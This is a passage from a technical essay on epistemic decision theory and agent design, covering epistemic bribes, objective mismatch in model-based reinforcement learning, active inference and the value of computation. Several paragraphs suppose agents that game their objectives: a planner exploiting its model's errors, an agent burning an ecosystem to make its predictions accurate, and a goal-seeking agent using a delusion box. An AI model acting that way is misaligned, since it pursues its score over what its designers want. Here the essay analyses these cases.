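In all these examples, the agent gives up accuracy to get something else. But Hilary Greaves (2013) described a case in which even an agent that cares only about accuracy would have a reason to adopt a plainly false belief, because doing so would make its other beliefs more accurate. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein 2017) calls this trade an epistemic bribe.

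Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is the probability she assigns to there being a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, x is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. If she manages to be certain that there is no child, x is 0 and all ten will come out.

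Under Brier's penalty, and with the best available forecast for the ten children, the results are:

| Emily's belief about the child she sees | Penalty for that belief | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a child (x = 1) | 0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| There is no child (x = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An intermediate value of x is no better than x = 0, because the expected total inaccuracy, 1 + 3x − 1.5x², rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1. With n children in the summerhouse, the total is 1 at x = 0 and n/4 at x = 1, so accepting the bribe lowers the total whenever there are more than four children. Other measures of accuracy may require more children, but Konek and Levinstein note that a case of this kind exists for every measure.

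Greaves thought it obviously irrational to deny that a child is there when the child is in plain view. She concluded that epistemic rationality can't consist in doing whatever makes one's beliefs most accurate overall. (In two of her other cases, Leap and Promotion, the belief affects the chance of the very event that it is about.)

Konek and Levinstein wanted to keep the idea that accuracy is what makes beliefs good. They reply that Greaves's argument conflates an epistemic state (a set of beliefs) with an epistemic act (coming to have those beliefs). Because the two have different directions of fit, an act is judged by its effects and a state by how well it matches the world. They illustrate this with God, whose belief that there is light might cause there to be light. While it is still dark, the belief is false, and its power to make itself true gives it no epistemic value.

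Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and all ten children have come out. Her penalty for inaccuracy is 1, because she denies that there is a child in front of her. With the world held as it is, the same beliefs with that one error corrected would have a penalty of 0, so they fit the world better than hers do. But if she actually changed her mind, each of the ten children would have had only an even chance of coming out, and she would expect a penalty of 5 for being certain that they all had. Taking the bribe is therefore the better act if accuracy is all she wants, but the state it puts her in is still irrational. According to Konek and Levinstein, epistemic rationality concerns that state rather than the act that produces it.

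This comparison depends on both what Emily can see and the probabilities she ends up with. If she somehow became sincerely certain that there was no child, the bribed beliefs would have the better expected score by her own probabilities under any strictly proper scoring rule.

### Discovering truth and creating it

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr raises a difficulty for this kind of calculation by arguing that what many philosophers call the expected accuracy of a set of beliefs isn't an expected value in any ordinary sense.

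Before Emily considers the offer, she is certain that there is a child in front of her and gives each of the ten others a probability of 0.5. By those probabilities, the bribed beliefs have an expected penalty of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while her own have 2.5, so she should keep her own. But if she adopted the bribed beliefs, her penalty would be 1, so 6 isn't what she could expect from having them.

Carr sees a dilemma for philosophers. They could use the ordinary rules of decision theory, which judge a set of beliefs by what the world would be like if the agent adopted it. These rules fit the idea that belief aims at truth, but sometimes require an agent to ignore its evidence or hold probabilities that contradict one another. Philosophers could instead hold the world fixed, as in the calculation that gives 6. That preserves the familiar requirements on rational belief, but the aim of having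 accurate beliefs no longer explains why anyone should obey them. Carr prefers the second option but thinks its supporters still have to explain what the calculation means.

Direction of fit is at least part of the answer. The figure of 6 measures how badly the bribed beliefs fit the world as Emily now takes it to be. This gives the number a meaning, but it also means accepting Carr's point that rational belief isn't a matter of doing whatever produces accuracy.

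Carr develops the point in *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* with a biologist who has found an isolated ecosystem that changes unpredictably. She can watch it and remain uncertain about much of it, or she can burn it to ash and know almost exactly what it will be like from then on. If inquiry aimed only at accurate beliefs, she would have to burn it. Ash is disorderly and might have many details she couldn't predict, so Carr lets her turn the ecosystem into a buried block of diamond instead. Watching might also teach her general laws of biology, so Carr adds many similar ecosystems that could teach her the same laws.

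Carr argues that people can come to have true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and that inquiry aims only at discovery. Garrabrant had the same worry about an epistemic subsystem that destroys surprising things to make its map more accurate. Without a delusion box, Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would also have a reason to burn the ecosystem. Their knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to watch it instead, because observing ash would rule out few hypotheses.

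Not everyone accepts the diagnosis. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* names Pettigrew among the philosophers who defend epistemic trades like Emily's. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a related rule for belief against the objection that it permits epistemic bribes.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the question is what an agent should do, all things considered. Carr allows that someone who wants the most accurate beliefs possible has a practical reason to accept such trades, even if the resulting beliefs are epistemically irrational. An agent whose utility function simply rewards accuracy is in this position, so it should take Emily's bribe for the same reason the patient should take the sugar pill.

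To prevent this, a designer has to reward discovery instead. Carr considers a proposal to count accuracy only about matters that the agent's present actions can't affect, including what would happen if it acted in one way or another. The biologist can already predict what a fire would do, so burning the ecosystem would teach her almost nothing about such matters, and it would stop her from learning what would have happened if she had watched without interfering.

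The proposal requires the agent to know which facts its actions can affect, and this isn't always clear. Carr gives the example of asking a partner whether they would like dumplings. The answer may reveal what the partner already wanted, or the partner may infer from the question that the person asking wants dumplings, and come to want them too.

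## Can one objective train both parts?

A designer can train a world model and a planner on one objective, but the world model then usually becomes less accurate or works for only one goal. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning tried this because accurate models did not always produce good plans. Researchers in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, wanted a single principle to explain perception and action. Their formula scores a plan by adding how much the agent would learn from it to how well it serves the agent's goal.

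### Objective mismatch

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A model-based program also learns a world model. It acts for a while, fits the model to what happened, uses the model to find a better policy, and starts again. The two parts usually have different objectives:

- Model: maximize Σ log p(s′ | s, a)
- Policy: maximize the expected total of r(s, a)

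Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gave to s′, the state that followed action a in state s, and r is the reward. The first sum is called the log-likelihood. Like Brier's penalty, the logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, and it doesn't depend on rewards.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and traced it to a habit from control engineering. Engineers traditionally fitted a model to data from a machine's whole operating range, then used it for any task. That works with unlimited data, but a learning robot has few trials, mostly close to its current task. Its model will be wrong somewhere, and the log-likelihood doesn't account for which errors affect the task.

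To measure the effect, Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half cheetah. They scored each model's likelihood on three kinds of data and compared it with the reward that a planner earned using the model. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives these correlations:

| Test data | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
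|---|---|---|
| Expert performances | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The program's own trials | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

If only accuracy mattered, the correlations would be close to 1. The bottom row is the least surprising, because most of those states were unlike anything in the program's own trials.

In another experiment, the researchers took a good cart-and-pole model and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner perform badly without lowering the model's likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result shows that such models exist, not that ordinary training often finds them.

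A planner can exploit its model's mistakes even though no part of these programs is trying to deceive another. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that a planner may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. If it compares a thousand plans, the one with the highest predicted reward is likely to be one that the model overrates.

Accuracy does help if there is enough of it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a theorem that limits how far a policy's predicted return can differ from its real one. If the policy stays close to the one that collected the data, the difference is at most about

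√2 γ R √ε / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and ε is how far the model's average log-likelihood falls below that of the true probabilities. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 10 only if ε is about 0.0000005 or less. Real models may do well with far less accuracy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

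Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best possible path. This helped when data was scarce, but a designer rarely knows the best path in advance. Training only on data very close to that path also made performance worse, because the model was no help when the cart strayed.

### Which errors matter?

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, separated the size of a model's errors from their location. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six variables matter to this task, such as the agent's position and whether the door is open, while six others, including a colour and a randomly moving object, do not.

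They added different amounts of noise to the two groups. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the first, whose noise was all in the irrelevant variables, and 37% of the time with the second. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with an error measure that weighted each variable by its effect on the value of the agent's situation.

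The experiment makes the contrast as clear as possible. The planner used an exact table of values that ignored the irrelevant variables, so noise in those variables could not affect its decisions. Wang and colleagues also knew the correct weights. They reported a negative result when they instead estimated the weights from a learned model, as most designers would have to.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that developers are repeating an older mistake when they judge world models mainly by how realistic their predicted images look. A model that is accurate everywhere would be good enough for planning, but a model of limited size can't be accurate everywhere and may not need to be.

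### Four families of solutions

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that proposed remedies and sorted them into four families:

- *Distribution correction* gives more weight to data that resembles what the current policy will encounter, or corrects simulated results for the model's errors.
- *Control as inference* treats learning a model and choosing actions as one problem in probability: which sequences of events would lead to success?
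- *Value equivalence* trains the model to predict how good the future will be, without requiring it to predict everything else.
- *Differentiable planning* builds the planner into the trainable program, so that poor results lead directly to changes in the model.

In Wei and colleagues' view, all four families share the principle that the model and the policy should both be trained to optimize return in the real environment. Value equivalence mostly changes how the model learns, while some control-as-inference methods train the model and the policy on exactly the same objective.

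### Value equivalence

A state's value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model is equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it always predicts the correct average value of the next state.

Suppose a faulty lift takes a delivery robot to the loading dock half the time and to the basement the other half. The dock is worth 10 to the robot, the basement 0 and the lobby 5. A model in which the lift always goes to the lobby is false, but it gives the correct average value, 5, so it is good enough for deciding whether to take the lift.

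Now suppose the robot gets a new goal, under which the dock, basement and lobby are worth 2, 4 and 9. The lift is really worth 3, but the model values it at 9. The model was right for the first goal, as is any model that gives the lobby a probability ℓ and splits the rest equally between the dock and the basement. Under the second goal, such a model values the lift at 3 + 6ℓ, which is right only if ℓ = 0. A model that is right for both goals must therefore be the true one.

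Wei and colleagues report that this pattern holds generally. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models pass, until only the true one remains. This fits the result of Richens and colleagues that an agent competent at many goals must contain an accurate world model, which an agent with only one goal does not need.

MuZero, a program DeepMind published in 2020, applies the idea on a large scale. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MuZero is trained to match targets for rewards, values and choices of action, but not for the next state. It nevertheless learned to play Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules.

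Later work found a fault in this kind of training. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that the usual training losses can favour the wrong model if the model makes random predictions. The lift shows why. Let the real chance of reaching the dock be 0.6, and let m be the model's estimate of it. A common form of training draws one destination from the model and one from experience, and penalizes the squared difference between their values. That difference is 100 if the destinations differ and 0 otherwise, so the average penalty is

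100 × [0.4m + 0.6(1 − m)] = 60 − 20m

This is lowest at m = 1, so training produces a model in which the lift always reaches the dock. The model assigns the lift a value of 10, but its true value is 6. The penalty has the same defect as an improper scoring rule.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting it from the loss. Deterministic models also avoid the fault, and they prove that such models can be good enough for one-step decisions even in a random world. In their experiments, stochastic models still sometimes performed better.

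They also found that training with MuZero's loss can produce wrong value estimates even when a stochastic world model is perfect. They recommend using the corrected loss for the model and a more conventional loss for the values. This partly undoes the merger, since each component again has its own objective.

### A shared lower bound

Eysenbach and colleagues gave both parts the same formula. They define

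L = E_q [Σ γᵗ r̃]

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p / q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

Here p is the real probability of each change of state, q is the model's probability, and the average is over events simulated with the model. Rewards must be positive. They prove that, for every model and every policy, L is no higher than the logarithm of the policy's real expected return. Raising L by improving either the model or the policy therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for that return.

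For a decision with only one step, the bound reduces to

log E_p[r] ≥ E_q[log r + log(p / q)]

Suppose the lift gives a reward of 9 or 1 with equal probability, while the stairs always give 4. The lift is better, since its average reward is 5. But the logarithm penalizes risk, so with an accurate model the right-hand side is 1.10 for the lift and 1.39 for the stairs, and the agent would take the stairs.

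The model that maximizes the bound gives each outcome a probability proportional to p × r, so it puts the chance of the good outcome at 0.9 instead of 0.5. The lift then scores 1.61, the logarithm of 5. The shared objective therefore leads the agent to the right choice but makes its model less accurate.

The log(p / q) term compensates for this optimism, so the agent doesn't overestimate its return. In a deterministic environment, the best model would be the true one. Over many steps, the simple version of the bound may fall below the real return, but Eysenbach and colleagues also give a more complicated version that can close the gap.

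The agent doesn't know p, so the method trains a third component, a classifier that distinguishes real changes of state from simulated ones. If it gives a change probability C of being real, C / (1 − C) serves as an estimate of p / q. Each round then has three kinds of update:

- The classifier learns to tell real events from simulated ones.
- The policy learns to earn reward in the simulation while avoiding events that the classifier finds unrealistic.
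- The model learns to produce events that look real and lead to high value.

In a grid world where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction, the method learned faster than a standard algorithm that had a perfect model. The method's own model predicted that slips would move the agent towards the goal. In another test, a coarse model couldn't represent the exact positions of obstacles. With the full method, the agent avoided areas where the model was unreliable, but without the classifier's penalty, it tried to go through a wall.

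The penalty discouraged exploration, which caused trouble on harder robot tasks. For those tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's objective but kept the new objective for the model, so the two parts no longer shared an objective. This version performed about as well as a leading accuracy-trained method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. Those results support the new way of training the model, but they don't test the shared bound. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the improvement in manipulation came from a more accurate model.

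### When the goal changes

A model trained for one goal may be of little use for the next. An accurate model doesn't have this problem if it covers the states the new goal requires. Wang and colleagues showed that the requirements can change sharply between tasks. They gave their grid world a second task, in which colour, previously irrelevant, determined which of two goals was safe. Models with the same total error then changed places in the ranking.

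The evidence on transfer is mixed. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues found that their optimistic model sped up learning on similar difficult tasks and did not slow it on dissimilar ones. Wei and colleagues describe a program called TD-MPC that learned 80 tasks together and then performed almost twice as well on new tasks as one trained from scratch. TD-MPC learns to predict its own later internal states as well as rewards and values. Nobody had checked how accurate its model was, so the result doesn't show whether training on many goals had made the model more accurate.

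Training for usefulness also makes a model harder to repair. If an engineer finds that an accuracy-trained model has the wrong destination for the lift, she can correct the error. In a value-equivalent model, that error may offset another, so correcting it alone could make the robot's decisions worse. A designer can add a penalty for inaccurate predictions to the model's objective, but then has to decide how heavily to weight the penalty.

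These methods help largely because ordinary models are limited. A large enough model can represent irrelevant details without neglecting the important ones. Wei and colleagues describe one value-based method that reached solutions similar to those from accuracy training when the neural network was large, but outperformed accuracy training when the network had fewer layers or when the researchers added distracting variables.

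In Bayesian theory, the mismatch can disappear. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every model that might be true, updates those probabilities on the evidence, and plans with all the models. The doctor choosing between two drugs did this. Her tally of cures and failures contained all the information the results gave about the new drug. Whether she wanted to cure the next patient or a thousand later ones affected which drug she tried, but not how she should interpret the result.

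Wei and colleagues accept that learning the model for accuracy is optimal in this setting, but it requires the agent to track its uncertainty about the entire model, which usually takes too much computation. Most programs instead use a single best guess or a few alternatives. They therefore have to tolerate some errors, and an accuracy score alone is a poor basis for deciding which ones.

### Active inference

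Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things act as if to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is a technical term for −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that a creature's model gives to its observation o. Since surprise is hard to calculate, the theory uses an upper bound on it called variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o)

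The first term measures how far the creature's beliefs q(s) about the hidden state of the world are from the exact Bayesian answer, and it is zero when they agree. Perception reduces F by changing the beliefs, and action can reduce it by changing what the creature observes, so a single quantity covers both directions of fit.

To choose a plan, the agent has to consider observations that it hasn't made yet. It does this with expected free energy, which for a plan π is

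G(π) = E[log q(s | π) − log p̃(s, o)]

The average is over the states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The distribution p̃ represents preferences by giving higher probability to observations the agent wants. If p̃(s, o) is written as q(s | o, π) × p̃(o), the formula splits in two:

G(π) = −E[log q(s | o, π) − log q(s | π)] − E[log p̃(o)]

The first average, the epistemic term, measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state to change when it sees the result. The second, the goal term, measures how well the expected observations match its preferences. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G, so it favours plans that are informative or rewarding, and especially plans that are both.

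Suppose that a robot can deliver a parcel on time, or take a detour past a noticeboard and deliver it late. The notice will answer a yes-or-no question whose answers seem equally likely, so it provides log 2, or 0.69, units of information. The robot's preferences give "on time" a probability of 0.6 and "late" 0.4. (It is equally happy with either notice or none, which adds the same amount to both plans.)

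| Plan | Goal term, −log p̃(o) | Information gained | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight there | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Take the detour | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The robot takes the detour. If its preferences were 0.9 for "on time" and 0.1 for "late", the totals would be 0.11 for the direct route and 1.61 for the detour, and it would take the direct route. It takes the detour whenever its preferences give "on time" less than twice the probability of "late".

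Because the goal term scores observations, this agent has a reason to use a delusion box, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did. The epistemic term counts against the box, but strong enough preferences would outweigh it. Some versions of the theory define preferences over states of the world rather than over observations.

### The dark-room problem

If living things try to avoid surprise, why don't they stay in a dark, silent room, where they could predict everything that happens? Predictability is also why Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent makes its delusion box output only zeros.

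In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), an article written as a conversation with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, Friston replied that surprise depends on what a creature expects. A dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that has evolved to live in one. Other creatures expect food, company and changing scenery, so they would find the room surprising and leave.

Suppose a creature's model gives a probability of 0.01 to an hour in a dark room and 0.05 to each of several street scenes. The surprise is 4.6 in the dark room and 3.0 in any of the street scenes. The street is less surprising even though the creature can't predict which scene it will see.

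The reply works, but it makes some expectations behave like desires. A creature locked in a dark room for a month should learn to predict darkness. If its expectations adapted fully, it would lose its reason to leave. To keep that reason, it needs some expectations that contrary evidence doesn't change, and these have the direction of fit of a desire.

Expected free energy explicitly separates what the agent predicts, q, from what it wants, p̃. The two parts share a formula, but the agent still needs accurate predictions and a separately specified goal. The epistemic term gives the agent another reason to leave the dark room, at least while there is something to learn elsewhere.

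### Does curiosity follow from the free-energy principle?

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that the epistemic term doesn't follow from minimizing free energy in the future. Variational free energy uses the beliefs that an agent holds in light of its observation. The natural way to extend it to a future observation is therefore to use the beliefs that the agent would hold after making it:

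E[log q(s | o, π) − log p̃(s, o)]

Expected free energy instead has q(s | π), the agent's beliefs before the observation, in the first position. The two formulas differ by exactly the expected information gain, so this substitution introduces curiosity into the theory.

Without it, the detour loses its credit of 0.69 and the totals become 0.51 and 0.92, so the robot goes straight there. Millidge and colleagues specify preferences differently, so that information gain is penalized, and conclude that the natural extension discourages exploration. They propose another objective that keeps an epistemic term and is based on the difference between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants.

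Wei and colleagues left active inference out of their survey and called the question of its unified objective open. Bert de Vries and colleagues have since offered an answer in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025). They show that an agent can plan with expected free energy by minimizing ordinary variational free energy, if its model includes extra terms for its preferences and for gaining information.

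This makes the mathematics consistent and lets planning use the same methods as perception, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The agent explores because the designer added a term that favours exploration, so free-energy minimization alone still doesn't explain why the agent should explore.

### Is the exchange rate right?

Expected free energy gives information a fixed weight relative to utility. If a designer converts utilities into preferences by making p̃(o) proportional to e^u, where u is the utility of observation o, one unit of information is worth one unit of utility. Rescaling the utilities changes this weight, but it remains the same for every fact that the model covers. The robot in the example would take its detour as readily to learn the lunch menu as to learn about a broken lift.

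The value of information has no such fixed price. The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella could consult three forecasts:

| Forecast | Information gained | Worth in utility | Worth per unit of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.61 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Moves her estimate to 0.25 or 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

No single value per unit of information fits all three. The less reliable forecast is worth more per unit because it provides half the benefit with about a quarter of the information. A designer could reduce the problem by leaving irrelevant facts out of the agent's model, but would have to know in advance which facts matter, as with value equivalence.

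The epistemic term can still be a useful approximation for a planner that doesn't consider how it would respond to what it learns. In the maze where a sign shows which of two goals is real, a fixed plan such as "read the sign, then go left" is no better than guessing. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* explains that the basic form of active inference scores plans by future states and ignores how the agent's beliefs might change. The epistemic term compensates by making the agent more likely to resolve its uncertainty before pursuing the goal.

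Ran Wei's *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) examines this more formally and shows that expected free energy approximates the best policy for a reward-seeking agent by using information gain as a proxy for the value of information.

A more recent form, sophisticated active inference, plans over future beliefs, so its goal term can already include the sign's value in leading to a better choice. If the agent wants information only for its usefulness, adding the epistemic term counts that benefit twice.

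## Can a limited agent make the comparison?

To compare expected values, an agent has to calculate them, which takes time it could spend acting. A limited agent therefore has to decide how much to think. It can treat thinking as one more action that uses time, but estimating what else it could do with that time also takes thought. Whatever it calculates, it has to estimate the value of better beliefs from its current ones.

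### The value of computation

I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose which lines to examine by how much each was likely to improve its move. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a general theory of this kind, and in 1991 they defined the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs a computation c and then goes on thinking in the best way, less the cost of all that thinking:

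VOC(c) = E[U(b′) − total cost of thinking] − U(b)

U(b) is the expected utility of the act that looks best given the agent's current beliefs b, and b′ is what the agent will believe when it stops computing. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

The formula is hard to use because the agent has to plan all its later thoughts before it can price the first one. Russell and Wefald therefore also used a one-step approximation, which treats each computation as if it were the last:

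VOC₁(c) = E[U(b₁)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b₁ is what the agent will believe after c alone.

Thinking differs from experimenting on the world. A doctor who tries a poor drug on a real patient may miss the chance to cure them, but simulating a patient takes the same computing time whichever drug is simulated. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) point out in *Selecting Computations* that formulas for real trials therefore lead an agent to examine options that look bad too rarely, and provide no point at which it should stop and act.

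The Gittins index doesn't carry over either. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and another is worth 1.75 or 0.25, all with even odds, and finding out the value of either costs 0.2. If there is also a third option worth 0, the agent should examine the first option before the second. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second. An index can't give the right order in both cases, because it would rank the first two options the same way whatever the third was worth.

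### Two lemmas

The one-step approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is worth 9 if two lemmas both hold and 0 otherwise. The agent gives each lemma an independent probability of 0.5 and can check either one for 0.2 units.

Without checking, B is worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, so the agent would choose A. If it checks one lemma and the lemma holds, B is worth 4.5, which is still less than A's value of 5. If the lemma fails, B is worth nothing. The agent chooses A in both cases, so the one-step value of the check is −0.2, and under the rule the agent stops thinking.

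If the agent could check both lemmas without reducing its payoff, it would choose B when both held and A otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6, a gain of 1. Two checks reduce the payoff by 0.4, but the agent can skip the second if the first lemma fails, so the average reduction is only 0.3. The true value of the first check is therefore 0.7.

Once the first lemma has held, checking the other raises the expected value from 5 to 7, so an agent that follows the one-step rule would correctly make the second check. But the agent never makes the first check, so it never has the chance to make the second.

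Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule recommends thinking, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. According to Callaway and colleagues, the rule is optimal if each further computation helps less than the one before. This condition can fail in their example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people where they are, but two or more might.

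Even so, the rule can be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello used it to beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule that looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. It solves the two-lemma problem because both lemmas concern B, but it can still stop too early. If A is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4, and B is equally likely to be worth 4.8 or 0, learning the value of only one option never changes the choice. Learning both would gain 0.2 on average, because there is a one-in-four chance that A is worth 4 and B is worth 4.8.

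The benefit of a computation usually lies between its one-step benefit and the benefit of knowing everything, so Callaway and colleagues estimate it as a weighted average of the two. Their program learns the weights from practice. For the first lemma, the two benefits are 0 and 1, so with equal weights the program would estimate 0.5 and check the lemma. In a test where a program had to decide when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, the learned rule scored at most about 5% below the best possible policy and averaged about 20% above the one-step rule.

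An agent that decides optimally when to stop thinking can still think for longer than the decision seems to justify. Hay and colleagues show that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff, but a single run has no such limit. In their example, one option succeeds half the time, and another is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. Suppose success is worth 1 and each simulation of the uncertain option subtracts 0.005 from the payoff. The best policy is to simulate until successes and failures differ by two. About 1 time in 650, the tally is level after 16 simulations and the agent runs a seventeenth. Together, the 17 simulations subtract 0.085, although learning the true success rate was worth only 0.083 at the start. Continuing is still the best choice, because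 with a level tally the agent's beliefs are the same as when it began.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent could ask whether that one is worth performing. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with saving for retirement. A saver deciding how much to put aside this year could first choose a method for working out the amount, and before that a method for choosing among methods, with no obvious place to stop.

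Subtracting a penalty for computation from utility doesn't help by itself. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, consider an agent that maximizes U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the utility of policy π and C(π) is the penalty for evaluating it. Maximizing U′ is another problem for a perfectly rational agent, and U′ leaves out the computation needed to solve it. This problem is also usually harder than maximizing U.

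Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by letting the agent ignore the effort of searching. The agent looks for the best policy, keeps the best answer it has found so far, and acts when something interrupts it. An observer might think that it had weighed utility against effort, although it never calculated the effort. This suits a delivery robot that must move once a second, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide for itself how long to deliberate.

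Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, makes the regress a problem for the theorist instead of the agent. He starts with the agent's possible actions and adds every way it has of reducing its uncertainty about them, then every way of reducing its uncertainty about those methods, and so on. He proves that if the process continues far enough, which may mean beyond all the finite levels, it reaches a set of options to which the next step adds nothing. The agent takes whichever option in this final set seems best to it, without working through the levels.

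Thorstad doubts that any limited agent faces this problem, since the higher levels quickly become more demanding to solve and bring little benefit. Lipman's proof does show that a theory can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing its best option, but it doesn't show how to build such an agent.

Russell and Subramanian come closer to a method in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program that its hardware could run in its environment. The designer compares whole programs, and the agent runs the best one without evaluating whether each computation is worthwhile. An engineer whose robot often meets problems like the two lemmas could compare "act at once" with "check until a lemma fails" and find that the second is better by 0.7 units per problem. Even if her search used up 700 units, the gains would make up for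 that after 1,000 problems.

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what would make it rational to stop deliberating at some finite point. Bounded optimality suggests that stopping is rational if no program the hardware could run would do better by thinking further. This can be true without the agent knowing it, but the designer has to find out, and she is limited too. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies of systems that choose their own computations use approximate or greedy solutions, or keep to small problems.

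A good program will sometimes make choices that look foolish. Thorstad imagines a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and later takes a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her rule may still be sensible, because comparing every hotel would take all evening. Thorstad argues that this does not by itself make the booking rational, because a sensible way of deciding can produce a bad decision.

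If an agent's inconsistent trades waste 3 units of utility, but noticing the inconsistency would take thought worth 4 units, the agent does better to leave the trades alone. The argument for a single exchange rate between accuracy and utility therefore has less force in practice.

### Why ordinary probability gives a calculation no value

The two-lemma example also breaks a rule of ordinary probability theory. A lemma is a mathematical statement. If the axioms imply it, an agent that is certain of the axioms must be certain of the lemma:

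If K implies L, then P(L) ≥ P(K), so P(K) = 1 gives P(L) = 1

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Under this assumption, the agent cannot assign a probability of 0.5 to a lemma that it could prove or disprove. If the lemma L holds, P(L) is already 1, so P(s | L) = P(s) for every state s. Learning L would then leave all the expected utilities the same, so the calculation is worth nothing.

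Lipman quotes a complaint about expected utility theory that the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox.

Lipman's approach lets an agent treat some logically impossible states as possible and rule them out by thinking. In one of his examples, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. An agent that thinks both cases equally likely values each option at $100. If it could find out whether the number is prime before choosing, it would expect 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = $150, so the calculation is worth up to $50.

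But only about 1 in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime. An agent that knows only this about the number should take the gamble, and the calculation is worth only about 9 cents to it. The agent therefore needs reasonable probabilities for statements it hasn't proved or disproved, as well as permission to be uncertain about mathematics.

### Logical induction

A limited agent can't get the probabilities it needs by trying to be perfectly consistent. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. An agent could begin with inconsistent probabilities and update them on whatever it proves, but its beliefs may then swing wildly instead of settling. Someone who has worked out more consequences can also offer it a set of bets that seem fair to it but together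 guarantee a loss.

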